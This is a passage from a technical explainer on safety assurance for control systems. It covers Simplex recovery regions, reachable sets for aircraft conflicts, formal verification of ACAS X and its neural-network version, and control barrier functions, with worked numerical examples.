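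Take the car model again, with ẋ₁ = x₂ and ẋ₂ = u, but put walls on both sides and add a speed limit. In suitable units, the position x₁ and the speed x₂ must both stay between −1 and 1, so the constraint set is a square box. The control limit is |u| ≤ 2. The backup controller applies u = −x₁ − x₂, which acts like a spring pulling the car to the centre and a damper slowing it down. One Lyapunov function for it is

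V(x) = 1.2x₁² + 0.2x₁x₂ + 1.1x₂².

Differentiating V and inserting the backup's command gives

V̇ = −0.2x₁² − 2x₂²,

which is negative everywhere except at the centre. The region V ≤ 1 is an ellipse that extends to about 0.92 in position and 0.96 in speed, so it fits inside the box. Within it, the backup never needs a command larger than about 1.27, which is within the control limit. The ellipse is therefore a valid recovery region.

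At (0.5, 0.5), V = 0.3 + 0.05 + 0.275 = 0.625, and the decision module accepts the state. At (0.8, 0.6), V = 0.768 + 0.096 + 0.396 = 1.26, and the module rejects it, even though the backup would recover the car from there. By the equations of motion, the position peaks at about 0.94, short of the wall, and the car enters the ellipse after about 0.8 units of time. The ellipse therefore contains only recoverable states, but not all of them.

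How often the module decides also affects how much of the ellipse the advanced controller can use. Suppose the car is at (0.5, 0.5) and the advanced controller commands the maximum, u = 2. After 0.1 units of time the car is at (0.56, 0.7), where V is about 0.994, just inside the ellipse. After 0.2 units it is at (0.64, 0.9), where V is about 1.50, outside the ellipse. A module that decides every 0.1 units can allow this command, but one that decides every 0.2 units must refuse it.

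### Making the ellipse as large as possible

Seto and Sha's 1999 report *An Engineering Method for Safety Region Development* deals with how to find such regions systematically. With more than two variables, trial and error is impractical, so engineers leave the search to a computer. They start with a linear model, in which the backup controller gives ẋ = Āx for a fixed matrix Ā, and look for a function V(x) = xᵀPx. The region V ≤ 1 is then an ellipsoid. Written in terms of the inverse matrix Q = P⁻¹, which must be positive definite, the problem is to

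maximise log det Q
subject to ĀQ + QĀᵀ ⪯ 0
and aₖᵀQaₖ ≤ 1 for every constraint aₖᵀx ≤ 1.

The ellipsoid's volume increases with the determinant of Q. The first condition ensures that V never rises under the backup controller. The sign ⪯ means that xᵀMx is never positive for the matrix M on its left. Because the unknown entries of Q appear only linearly, the condition is a linear matrix inequality. The second condition keeps the ellipsoid inside each face of the constraint set. Control limits fit the same form, because a linear backup controller's command is a linear function of the state. The problem is convex, so any local optimum is global and a standard solver can find the largest ellipsoid.

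For the car, the largest ellipse can be found by hand. To fit in the box, the ellipse must have both diagonal entries of Q at most 1, so det Q cannot exceed 1, and the identity matrix reaches that value. The largest ellipse is therefore the unit circle, x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1, which has about 14 percent more area than the first ellipse. Under the backup, x₁² + x₂² changes at the rate −2x₂², so the circle is forward invariant. The rejected state (0.8, 0.6) lies on its edge, since 0.64 + 0.36 = 1.

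But the larger region gives a weaker guarantee of how fast the car recovers. In the first ellipse, V̇ is never above about −0.166V, so V at least halves every 4.2 units of time. The circle has no such minimum rate, because x₁² + x₂² momentarily stops falling whenever the car is at rest. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (Adhikary and Dey, 2026) criticises existing backup designs for setting no deadline for recovery. Engineers can impose a minimum rate μ by changing the first condition to ĀQ + QĀᵀ + μQ ⪯ 0, which usually makes the ellipsoid smaller.

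### The pendulum and the F-16 landing

The Simplex researchers demonstrated their architecture on an inverted pendulum, a rod hinged to a motor-driven cart that has to keep moving to hold the rod upright. It makes a good test because a bad controller soon drops the rod. A short calculation shows where recovery becomes impossible. For a rod of length l with its weight at the tip, a small lean θ and a cart acceleration a,

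θ̈ = (g/l)θ − a/l.

The quantity s = θ + θ̇√(l/g) combines the lean with the speed of the fall. It changes at the rate ṡ = √(g/l)(s − a/g), where a is the cart's acceleration. Once s exceeds the cart's greatest acceleration divided by g, it keeps growing whatever the controller does. If the cart can accelerate at up to 2 m/s², the limit is about 0.2 radians, so a rod at rest cannot be recovered from a lean of more than about 12 degrees. An upright rod 1 m long cannot be recovered if it is already falling faster than about 37 degrees per second.

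The actual limit is tighter because the track has ends, so the decision module needs the cart's position and speed as well as the rod's angle and rate of fall. The ellipsoid must fit within all the limits on the track, the angle and the motor. An untested controller may move the cart in any way that keeps the system's state inside the ellipsoid, and the backup controller takes over before the rod leans too far.

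Seto, Enrique Ferreira and Theodore Marz applied the method to aircraft in a case study for the institute, published in 2000. They used linear matrix inequalities to develop a backup controller for landing an F-16 automatically. A landing aircraft has no resting point like the rod's upright position, but engineers can describe its state by its deviation from a planned approach in height, speed and attitude. Zero deviation then replaces the upright position, and the recovery region moves along the approach with the aircraft.

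Under this description, touching the runway at the end of the planned approach counts as success. Auto GCAS has no planned approach to compare the aircraft with, so it has to switch off when the pilot lowers the landing gear. The drawback is that a linear model is accurate only near the speed and configuration for which engineers derived it, so the region must be small enough for the model to remain accurate.

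### Recoverable states outside the region

The backup interrupts the advanced controller unnecessarily in every state that the region wrongly excludes. Even the best ellipse excludes some recoverable states. For example, a car at (0.9, −0.9) is near the right-hand wall but moving away from it. The backup would bring it to the centre without breaking any limit, but x₁² + x₂² is 1.62 there, so the state lies far outside the unit circle.

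An ellipsoidal recovery region fits the constraints less closely as the number of variables grows. A circle fills 79 percent of the smallest square around it, but a four-dimensional ball fills only 31 percent of its box, and a six-dimensional ball 8 percent. These figures overstate the loss because much of the remaining space is unrecoverable anyway. Regions with flat faces can fit more closely, but they become unwieldy in many dimensions.

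Another remedy is to combine the stored ellipsoid with an onboard calculation. If the state is outside the ellipsoid, the computer predicts whether the backup would bring it inside within a fixed time without breaking a constraint. This is an implicit safe set with the ellipsoid as its backup set, and it would accept the car at (0.8, 0.6). On an inverted pendulum with a limited motor, researchers found that such a combination gave a usable region 227 percent larger than that of an earlier method.

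*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) presents Barrier-based Simplex, which proves the backup controller safe with a barrier certificate, a function of the state whose sign separates safe states from unsafe ones. The recovery region no longer has to be an ellipsoid. The method also derives the switching conditions automatically, using a Taylor expansion to estimate the certificate's next value from its current value and rates of change.

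For the car at (0.5, 0.5) with u = 2, V is 0.625 and rises at a rate of 3.05, so the first-order estimate of V 0.1 units of time later is 0.930. The second-order term adds 0.062, giving 0.992, close to the true value of 0.994. A safe rule must also allow for the remaining error. Evaluating these terms takes little computing time. The researchers report that their rules were not overly conservative. They tested the rules in simulations of microgrids, which are small local power networks, with neural networks as the advanced controllers. The system stayed safe even when they attacked the neural networks.

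### Switching back and forth

If a faulty advanced controller keeps pushing the car towards the edge of the region, the decision module switches to the backup, which moves the car slightly inwards. The module then returns control to the advanced controller, which pushes outwards again, and the cycle repeats many times a second. Engineers call this chattering. It does not break the safety proof, since every step still begins inside the region, but it jerks the car and wears out its motors.

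A second threshold prevents rapid switching. The module can hand control to the backup near V = 1 and return it to the advanced controller only once V has fallen to 0.5. In the first ellipse, V halves at least every 4.2 units of time, so the backup never holds control for longer than 4.2 units. Lowering the second threshold would make switches less frequent but keep the backup in control for longer.

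Dunlap and colleagues distinguish unlatched switching, which can return control to the primary controller at any step, from latched switching, which leaves the backup in charge until a stated condition holds. They suggest latching when the ordinary protection is insufficient or when an operator wants time to investigate strange behaviour. Latching requires a safe way for the vehicle to wait. Their spacecraft can circle its docking target on an elliptical path that uses no fuel, but an aircraft on its final approach cannot wait in this way. They also describe filters that change the requested command as little as possible instead of replacing it, which makes the intervention smoother.

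### Trusting the backup

Simplex relies on the backup controller for safety, so the backup is the one that must be proven safe. If the two controllers share a computer, one fault could disable both. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), which concerns neural networks, describes a platform that divides one computer into two isolated domains to limit such interference. Other researchers restart the whole computer after a fault, and they have tested this on an inverted pendulum and a model helicopter. Their recovery region has to leave enough margin for the machine to stay safe during the restart.

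Physical damage is harder to isolate. If a motor weakens, the backup may be unable to recover from states that were safe before. Robust versions of Simplex monitor how far the machine has departed from its model and use a backup that tolerates certain kinds of damage, but engineers must still have anticipated those kinds.

Black-box Simplex removes the need to verify the backup controller in advance. At each step, the advanced controller computes its next command, and the backup controller computes a sequence of commands to run after it. The decision module predicts the whole path and checks that it stays in the constraint set and ends in a state where the vehicle can remain safe, such as parked. If the path passes, the vehicle carries out the advanced controller's command and the module stores the backup sequence. If it fails, the vehicle follows the sequence stored at the previous step.

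The vehicle therefore always has a checked escape plan, provided it starts with one. Even a neural network can serve as the backup program, since any proposal that fails the check is discarded. But engineers must still trust the prediction and the model behind it, and the check must finish within each time step. If the backup program seldom proposes a sequence that passes, the vehicle stays safe but spends most of its time carrying out old escape plans.

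## Reachable sets for aircraft on converging courses

Auto GCAS can locate the ground with a map, but where another aircraft will be in a minute depends on which way its pilot turns. To keep the own aircraft clear in either case, control theorists treat the other aircraft as an opponent trying to cause a collision. They look for every state from which it can force one, whatever the own aircraft does. These states form the backward reachable set, so called because the calculation starts at the collision and works backwards in time.

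Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005), in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, developed a method for computing reachable sets and tried it on air traffic over the western United States. Their failure set contains every state in which two aircraft are within five nautical miles of each other, the horizontal separation the FAA requires, rather than only states of physical contact. If the calculation reaches far enough back in time, the reachable set stops growing, and the states outside it form the viability kernel of a game that includes the opponent.

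### Two aircraft in three variables

In the model, both aircraft fly level at constant speed and can only turn. Each has two position coordinates and a heading, which makes six numbers. But the distance between the aircraft doesn't depend on where in the sky they are, so three numbers are enough: how far ahead of the own aircraft the other one is (x₁), how far to its left (x₂), and the difference between their headings (x₃). With v₁ and v₂ for the speeds of the own and the other aircraft, and u and w for their turn rates, the dynamics are

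ẋ₁ = −v₁ + v₂ cos x₃ + u x₂
ẋ₂ = v₂ sin x₃ − u x₁
ẋ₃ = w − u.

The term −v₁ accounts for the own aircraft flying towards whatever is ahead of it. The terms with v₂ describe the other aircraft's motion. The terms u x₂ and −u x₁ appear because the coordinates turn with the own aircraft, so when it turns left, everything around it appears to swing to the right.

### The closest approach as a score

Whether the opponent can force a collision is a yes-or-no question, and such questions are awkward to compute with. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2024) explain in *The Safety Filter* that Rufus Isaacs, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s and 1960s, replaced the question with a contest over the closest distance between the two aircraft. The pursuer tries to minimize this distance, and the evader tries to maximize it. If it falls below a chosen limit, the pursuer has won the original game. The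 best strategies for the contest are also best for the yes-or-no game.

For the aircraft, let r be the required separation and define

ℓ(x) = √(x₁² + x₂²) − r,

which is negative when the aircraft are too close. Time runs from some negative t up to 0. The value function φ(x, t) is the lowest ℓ that occurs between t and 0 if the aircraft start in state x and both sides play their best. If φ(x, t) is zero or negative, x belongs to the backward reachable set.

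Nobody could find φ by trying every pair of flight paths. Mitchell and colleagues proved that it solves a differential equation instead, the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation:

∂φ/∂t + min{0, H(x, ∇φ)} = 0, with φ(x, 0) = ℓ(x)

H(x, p) = max over u, min over w, of p · F(x, u, w).

F is the right-hand sides of the three equations of motion, and p is ∇φ, the slope of φ in each of the three variables. The product p · F is therefore the rate at which φ changes as the aircraft move. The own aircraft chooses u to make this rate as high as possible, and the opponent chooses w to make it as low as possible. Under the condition at t = 0, when no time is left, the score is the present distance minus r.

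Without the minimum with zero, φ would depend only on the distance between the aircraft at the final moment, and the own aircraft could "avoid" a collision by flying through the other aircraft before time ran out. The minimum stops φ from rising as the calculation goes back in time, so a loss of separation still counts even if the aircraft are far apart again by the final moment.

In this game the best turns can be written down directly. If U and W are the highest turn rates of the own and the other aircraft,

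H = −p₁v₁ + v₂(p₁ cos x₃ + p₂ sin x₃) + U|p₁x₂ − p₂x₁ − p₃| − W|p₃|.

The own aircraft turns left at its maximum rate if p₁x₂ − p₂x₁ − p₃ is positive and right if it is negative. The value function therefore gives both the warning and the escape manoeuvre.

A computer solves the equation on a grid of states, starting with φ = ℓ at every grid point. At each step, it estimates the slopes of φ from neighbouring points, computes H, and moves back a short time Δt by adding Δt × min{0, H} to φ. Suppose both aircraft fly at 240 m/s, and the other aircraft is directly ahead of the own aircraft and pointing at it. At the first step p = (1, 0, 0), so H = −480 m/s and φ falls by 480 m for each second stepped back. If the other aircraft is directly behind and pointing away, H = +480 m/s, so min{0, H} is zero and φ does not change.

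### How far ahead the danger extends

Symmetry gives a lower bound on the size of the set without numerical computation. If two identical aircraft fly straight at each other and the opponent mirrors every turn of the own aircraft, they stay symmetric about an imaginary wall halfway between them, and the distance between them is always twice the own aircraft's distance from that wall. Turning away from a wall straight ahead takes at least one turning radius R, so the aircraft must start at least 2R + r apart to stay at least r apart.

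At 240 m/s and a turn rate of 1.5 degrees per second, R is about 9.2 km. With r at five nautical miles (9.3 km), the reachable set extends at least 27.6 km (about 15 nautical miles) ahead of the aircraft. An opponent behind the aircraft, on the same heading and at the same speed, never catches up if both fly straight, so the set extends little further than r in that direction.

Mitchell and colleagues let the opponent respond to each turn at the instant it begins. The opponent knows the own aircraft's present input but not its future ones, which is slightly more than a real pilot would know. They chose this rule because an error in the opponent's favour makes the unsafe set too large rather than too small.

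### Checking the sets against recorded flights

Mitchell and colleagues checked their program against points on the edge of the set that can be found by hand when the two vehicles are identical. Over about 240,000 such points, the largest error was roughly one grid cell and the average was under 3 percent of a cell. The errors went in both directions. The program is designed to compute the set as accurately as possible, not to guarantee that it contains every dangerous state, so a designer who needs that guarantee has to add a margin.

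They then applied the method to recorded traffic from the Oakland control centre, which covers northern California and Nevada. For each pair of aircraft they played the game twice, once with each aircraft as the evader, and looked up the result in sets computed beforehand for realistic speeds and turn rates. In one case, an aircraft flying from Anchorage to Los Angeles entered the reachable set of another arriving in San Francisco from Philadelphia. Later radar data showed that the controller had resolved the conflict by ordering the San Francisco flight to descend.

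In about 1,600 examples, the method caught all potential conflicts and raised three false alarms. Three is surprisingly few for a method that assumes a hostile pilot. It probably raised so few because cruising aircraft are usually far apart, so even a pessimistic reachable set seldom contains another aircraft. Near a busy airport, where aircraft pass closer together, the method would probably raise many more false alarms.

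### The cost of each extra variable

Grid size limits the method. With 100 points per variable, the three-variable game needs 100³ = 10⁶ points, or 8 megabytes at eight bytes per point. The original six coordinates would have needed 10¹² points, or 8 terabytes, so switching to relative coordinates made the grid a million times smaller. Ten variables would need 10²⁰ points, or 800 million terabytes.

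In 2005 Mitchell and colleagues could explore systems with up to three variables interactively, while four or five were slow but feasible. Almost twenty years later, Hsu and colleagues put the limit at six. Faster computers help little because the computation grows exponentially with the number of variables, so a machine a hundred times larger can handle only one more. Recent grid-based work stays within this range. *Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Spacecraft Collision Avoidance* (2026) models the same kind of game between two spacecraft, using four relative variables. It also computes the states from which a spacecraft can reach a desired waypoint.

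Getting somewhere safely requires combining the two calculations. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017), an overview of the field, calls the result the reach-avoid set, meaning the states from which a system can reach a target while obeying its constraints throughout. Including a target means that a car can't meet the specification just by staying parked, but every variable added to describe the goal or the surroundings makes the grid larger.

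### Splitting the problem

Decomposition replaces one large grid with several small ones. With 100 grid points per variable, splitting a six-variable problem into two three-variable ones reduces the total from 10¹² points to 2 × 10⁶. Mitchell and Tomlin published an early form of this method in *Overapproximating Reachable Sets by Hamilton-Jacobi Projections* (2002).

Two aircraft collide only if they overlap both horizontally and vertically. If each pilot can climb and turn independently, one small calculation finds the states from which the opponent can force a horizontal overlap within the next minute, and another does the same for a vertical overlap. Any state from which the opponent can force a collision in that time must appear in both results, so a state missing from either one is safe for that minute.

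The converse fails because the opponent may be able to force a horizontal overlap after 20 seconds and a vertical one after 50, but never both at once. The combined result then classifies a safe state as dangerous. According to Mitchell and colleagues, any error from projecting onto fewer variables is in this direction. Decomposition thus keeps the guarantee, apart from the numerical error of each small grid, but causes nuisance activations. Their number depends on how strongly the omitted variables affect the remaining ones.

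### Neural approximations

Another way to avoid the grid is to represent φ with a neural network. Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin developed DeepReach, which uses a network to estimate the value function at a given time and state. The network can be trained without examples of correct values. During training, the computer draws random times and states, inserts the network's estimate into the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation, and adjusts the network to shrink the difference between the two sides. Memory use depends on the size of the network instead of the number of grid points. Hsu and colleagues mention deep reinforcement learning as another option, in which the network learns from simulated attempts to stay safe.

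Using a neural network removes the assurance about states that the training did not sample. The network may satisfy the equation almost exactly on average and still be badly wrong in a small region, and a small error matters most at the boundary. If the true φ is −20 m and the network returns +10 m, the aircraft treats as safe a state from which the opponent can force a loss of separation. Refining a grid reduces its errors in a predictable way, but more training is not guaranteed to do the same for a network.

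Testing can restore a weaker, statistical guarantee. Suppose engineers draw N random states from those the network classifies as safe, simulate an encounter from each, and see no failure. If more than a fraction ε of all the states classified as safe were unsafe, the chance of seeing no failure would be at most (1 − ε)ᴺ. With ε = 0.001, about 6,900 simulations without a failure bring this chance down to 0.001. The engineers can then be 99.9 percent confident that at most one in a thousand of the states classified as safe is unsafe.

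That statement applies to an average over the sampled states, while the original set covered every state. It also holds only for the opponent in the simulations. If the simulated pursuer follows a strategy derived from the same faulty network, it may miss the attack that would expose the fault.

### A safe region for each piece of advice

Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which warns pilots about other aircraft. The FAA set out to replace it with ACAS X, which chooses advisories using a table computed in advance. For each combination of positions and speeds, the table lists a score for each possible advisory, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more", and the system issues the one with the highest score.

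The table's designers assigned probabilities to the aircraft's future motion instead of assuming a hostile pilot. They set a large penalty for a near collision and a small one for each advisory, to discourage unnecessary alerts, and had a computer find the advice with the best expected result. But a good expected score does not show that a given piece of advice is safe, because an average can be good despite rare failures.

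Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, therefore worked out separately where each advisory is safe and compared the results with the table. Their failure set is much smaller than the one implied by the controllers' five-nautical-mile separation. It contains the states in which the aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, a volume shaped like an ice-hockey puck around the aircraft receiving the advisory.

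Their flight model is simple. Seen from above, both aircraft fly straight, and the other one also keeps its vertical speed. The own pilot obeys the advisory within a stated delay and with at least a stated vertical acceleration a. For a climb advisory, the worst permitted response is to accelerate at exactly a until the aircraft reaches the lowest vertical speed allowed, c, and then hold that speed. If the aircraft starts with vertical speed v, its height gain after t seconds is

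at²/2 + vt  while it is still accelerating, and
ct − (c − v)²/2a  after that.

Every other permitted response takes the aircraft higher, so an intruder is safe if, at every moment, it is beside or below the puck as the puck moves along this lowest path.

Suppose two aircraft at the same height approach head-on at a closing speed of 800 feet per second. One is in level flight and is advised to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. Its vertical acceleration a is a quarter of gravity, about 8 feet per second squared. Once it reaches the advised climb rate, its height gain after t seconds is 25t − 39 feet, which passes 100 feet after about 5.6 seconds. The aircraft close by about 4,440 feet in that time. With the puck's radius of 500 feet added, the advisory is safe if the other aircraft is more than about 4,940 feet away. If the pilot flies level for five seconds before responding,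 that distance rises to about 8,940 feet.

Jeannin and colleagues proved these regions correct with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that mix discrete decisions with continuous motion. They wrote each region in two forms and proved the forms equivalent. One refers to every future moment, as in the puck argument, and was easier to prove safe. The other is a list of inequalities that a computer can check quickly. The regions contain symbols instead of fixed numbers, so the proofs still hold when the designers change the table.

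### 648 billion states

The designers had divided each of the table's seven variables into between 25 and 187 uneven steps, giving about 648 billion states. Jeannin and colleagues checked the advice at these states in about eight days on a cluster of 480 processor cores. They counted a conflict only if the table's advice failed their condition and some other advisory would have passed.

The first comparison covered the roughly 196 billion states in which the system had not already issued an advisory. It produced about 15 billion conflicts, or nearly 8 percent. In one of them, the own aircraft is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute towards an intruder 600 feet above it, which is descending at 1,500 feet per minute. They are 4,000 feet apart horizontally and closing at 200 feet per second. If both kept their vertical speeds, they would pass after 20 seconds with the own aircraft about 560 feet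 higher. The table's advice was "do not climb". If the own aircraft levels off, it gains only about 70 more feet while the intruder descends 500, and the two pass about 30 feet apart.

The ACAS X team had found the same fault in simulations and was correcting it, but regarded many of the other conflicts as false alarms. The first condition had required every advisory to remain safe forever, whereas the system often begins with mild advice and strengthens it a few seconds later if necessary. Jeannin and colleagues therefore defined an advisory as "safeable" if it is safe or if later advice can still make it so. This definition is closer to a reachable set, since it depends on whether an escape remains.

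Under the new condition, the number of conflicts fell to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the pilot's assumed delay and acceleration. The upper figure is about 0.14 percent of all states. In another 11 to 14 billion states, no available advisory met the condition. In some of these, a collision may be inevitable. Others may be harmless, because the researchers proved that their conditions are sufficient for safety but not that they are necessary.

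The check also assumed perfect knowledge of both aircraft and covered only the states stored in the table, while the real system interpolates between them. More importantly, the intruder in the model never changes course or vertical speed, so the proofs don't cover an intruder that turns or levels off. A worst-case game would cover these manoeuvres, but it would also produce larger unsafe regions and more alerts. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2022) later returned to the game formulation in *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, modelling the encounter in a logic designed for such games.

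### Ten properties of a neural network

ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, advises horizontal turns. Its table took up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for certified avionics, so engineers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce it in less than 3 megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Its five inputs are the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's relative heading and the speeds of the two aircraft. The first three are the relative coordinates of the two-aircraft game, with the position given as a distance and an angle.

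Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but no number of tests covers every input to a network. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, found a way to prove statements about whole ranges of inputs. Each of a network's 300 hidden units either passes its input on or outputs zero. Once it is known which units do which, the network is a set of linear equations that standard software can solve. There are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to try. Their program instead lets the units violate their rule temporarily, repairs the violations one by one, and splits the problem into cases only when repairs keep failing. (It extends the simplex method of linear programming, which has nothing to do with the Simplex architecture.)

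The ten properties tested came from expectations of what sensible advice looks like. The system should not order unnecessary turns, give inconsistent advice within a region, or order strong turns when the aircraft are still far from losing vertical separation. One property requires that, in certain situations, the network never report "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead. Another requires "strong right" when an intruder is near and approaching from the left.

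Six of the ten properties held in every network tested for them. Another held in 41 of 45 networks, with no answer for the other four, and one was too hard to decide. The program found violations of the remaining two. In one network, an input produced advice that disagreed with the original table, and the researchers planned to retrain that network. The other property said that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-rated advice when the intruder is distant and much slower. It failed in 35 of 36 networks, but the researchers dropped the requirement and kept the networks. They considered the violations acceptable because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice.

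Each of the ten properties relates the network's inputs at one moment to its advice at the same moment. None refers to a collision or to where the aircraft will be ten seconds later. A network could give the advice "strong right" in every state where the property requires it and still give it too late for a turn of three degrees per second to prevent a collision. A network that agrees with the table may also fail to prevent one, because the table itself may be wrong, as Jeannin and colleagues found for the version that gives vertical advice. Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with the earlier, conference version of that work to prove that an aircraft following the networks' advice avoids collisions.

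## Barrier certificates and control barrier functions

A barrier certificate is a function of a system's state that proves the system never enters its failure set. Engineers check it one state at a time, as with the ten properties of ACAS Xu, but the result covers all future time. Control barrier functions, which came about ten years later, use the same idea to limit the inputs a driver or controller may apply while the vehicle is moving.

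### Proof without trajectories

Prajna and Jadbabaie (2004), in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, introduced the method for systems that combine continuous motion with sudden switches, such as a car changing gear. Without switches, the system moves according to ẋ = f(x), where f already includes the controller's commands. Let X₀ be the set of possible starting states and X_u the failure set. A barrier certificate is a smooth function B with

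B(x) ≤ 0 for every x in X₀,
B(x) > 0 for every x in X_u,
∇B(x) · f(x) ≤ 0 for every state x.

The left side of the third condition is the rate at which B changes as the system moves. B starts at or below zero and never rises, so the system cannot reach a state where B is positive. B uses the opposite sign convention from h in earlier sections, so it corresponds to −h.

This proof doesn't require solving the equations of motion. *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* points out that it also doesn't require computing reachable sets, which makes uncertainty easier to include. If a disturbance can take a range of values, the third condition must hold for every value in that range.

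The same work extends the method to random disturbances, giving an upper bound on the probability of failure. If B is never negative, is at least 1 throughout the failure set, and never rises on average, then the probability of ever reaching the failure set is at most the starting value of B. A system that starts at B = 0.02 has at most a 2 percent chance of failing.

### Searching for sums of squares

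Take the car from the Simplex example, whose backup controller acts like a damped spring, with ẋ₁ = x₂ and ẋ₂ = −x₁ − x₂. Suppose it starts where x₁² + x₂² ≤ 0.25, and there is a wall at x₁ = 1. The function B = x₁² + x₂² − 0.5 is a barrier certificate, as three rearrangements show:

−B = (0.25 − x₁² − x₂²) + 0.25
B = 2(x₁ − 1) + (x₁ − 1)² + x₂² + 0.5
−Ḃ = 2x₂²

The bracket in the first line is nonnegative at every starting state, so B is negative there. At or beyond the wall, x₁ − 1 is zero or positive, and the other terms in the second line are squares and a positive constant, so B is positive. The third line is a square, so B never rises.

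A computer can search for such rearrangements. A polynomial p is a sum of squares if

p(x) = z(x)ᵀ M z(x),

where z lists the products of variables up to half the degree of p, and the matrix M is positive semidefinite, meaning that vᵀMv is never negative for any vector v. The unknown entries of M and the unknown coefficients of B appear only linearly, so the search is a convex problem, like the search for the largest ellipsoid in the Simplex architecture. *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates* uses certificates to find recovery regions for a water tank pump and for a car that must obey a stop sign.

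The problem grows more slowly than a grid. With ten variables and polynomials of degree four, M has 66 rows, compared with 10²⁰ points for the Hamilton–Jacobi grid. *Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification* therefore calls the search computationally scalable. But a low-degree polynomial may fit the safe set poorly, and raising the degree makes M much larger. With twenty variables and degree six, M has 1,771 rows and about 1.6 million distinct entries, which is more than standard solvers can usually handle.

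The method also requires polynomial dynamics, so engineers have to approximate tyre forces and the sines and cosines in an aircraft model. A failed search does not show that the system is unsafe, because a certificate may exist at a higher degree and some nonnegative polynomials are not sums of squares.

### From a fixed controller to a limit on inputs

A barrier certificate applies to a controller that engineers have already chosen. To protect a car with an unknown driver, they need a condition on the input u. Prajna and Jadbabaie's third condition is too strict. For the car approaching a wall, it requires ḣ = −2x₂(1 + u) ≥ 0 everywhere, so the driver would have to brake fully at any distance. Nagumo's condition applies only on the boundary, and a computer that samples the state at intervals will almost never sample it exactly there.

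A control barrier function lies between these extremes. It requires

ḣ ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. On the boundary h is zero, and this is Nagumo's condition. Inside the safe set h may fall, but more slowly the smaller it gets. It follows that h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt), so h never reaches zero if it starts above it. If a disturbance pushes the car slightly outside the set, −αh becomes positive and the condition requires h to rise again. A function h qualifies as a control barrier function only if at least one permitted input satisfies the inequality at every state in the set.

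For the car, −2x₂(1 + u) + αh ≥ 0 becomes

u ≤ −1 + αh/(2x₂).

With α = 0.5 and a speed of x₂ = 2, which is 16 m/s in the units of the road example, the limit tightens as the car approaches:

| Distance to the wall | h | Highest permitted u | Effect on the driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (80 m) | 16 | 1 | none, even full acceleration is allowed |
| 6 (48 m) | 8 | 0 | may hold speed but not accelerate |
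| 3 (24 m) | 2 | −0.75 | must brake at three quarters of full force |
| 2 (16 m) | 0 | −1 | must brake fully |

A larger α delays the intervention and makes it more abrupt. With α = 5, the driver is unrestricted until the car is 2.8 units from the wall, and the car must still brake fully at 2 units.

A safety filter enforces the limit with as little change to the driver's request as possible. At each moment it solves

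minimise ‖u − u_des‖²
subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −αh(x) and u ∈ U,

where u_des is the requested input. In most vehicle models ḣ is linear in u, so this is a quadratic program, which a small computer can solve many times a second. For the car, the answer is simply the smaller of the driver's request and the limit.

Hobbs and colleagues compared this filter with Simplex in a simulation of a car whose controller keeps accelerating towards the wall. Simplex switched from full acceleration to full braking, while the filter reduced the acceleration gradually. The filter kept the car slightly further from the boundary because of the α term. It also needed no backup controller, provided the engineers already had a formula for the safe set.

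### Adaptive cruise control and the half-speedometer rule

One of the first applications was adaptive cruise control, which holds a chosen speed but slows down behind a slower car. Aaron Ames, Jessy Grizzle and Paulo Tabuada presented it at a conference in 2014 and developed it further with Xiangru Xu in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016). Their safety requirement comes from a rule of thumb for drivers that the gap in metres should be at least half the speedometer reading in kilometres per hour. With the gap D in metres and the speed v in metres per second, the rule is D ≥ 1.8v, or a headway of at least 1.8 seconds.

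The quadratic program treats the chosen speed as a goal and the headway as a constraint. The car therefore drives at the chosen speed on a clear road and slows down when that speed would violate the headway constraint. Ames, Xu and colleagues demonstrated the method on cruise control and lane keeping, with actuator limits.

A simplified version shows how the rule becomes a limit on acceleration. Let h = D − 1.8v and let the car ahead hold a constant speed v_L. Then ḣ = v_L − v − 1.8u, and the condition becomes

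u ≤ (v_L − v + α(D − 1.8v))/1.8.

Suppose a car at 25 m/s follows one at 20 m/s, with α = 0.25 per second. At a gap of 65 m, the following car may hold its speed but not accelerate. At 45 m, the required headway, it must brake at 2.8 m/s².

But the headway rule alone does not define a safe set. A car at 30 m/s that comes up behind one at 10 m/s obeys the rule at a gap of 54 m, but would have to brake at 11 m/s² to keep obeying it. If the brakes can deliver only 8 m/s², the car will violate the rule whatever it does. To avoid this, it must start braking at a gap of about 56 m. If the designers also limit braking to a comfortable 2.5 m/s², it must start at about 102 m.

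The headway convention gave the engineers a failure set that drivers already recognised, although a car with a headway of 1.7 seconds is in that set without having crashed. Whether the car can obey the convention from a given state still depends on how hard it can brake. The calculation also assumes that the car ahead doesn't brake.

### Aircraft that must turn, not stop

*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (Molnar, Kannan and colleagues, 2024) presents filters to keep an aircraft away from other aircraft and behind a geofence, a boundary it must not cross. The aircraft model has seven state variables (three for position, three for orientation and one for speed) and three inputs (forward acceleration, roll rate and pitch rate).

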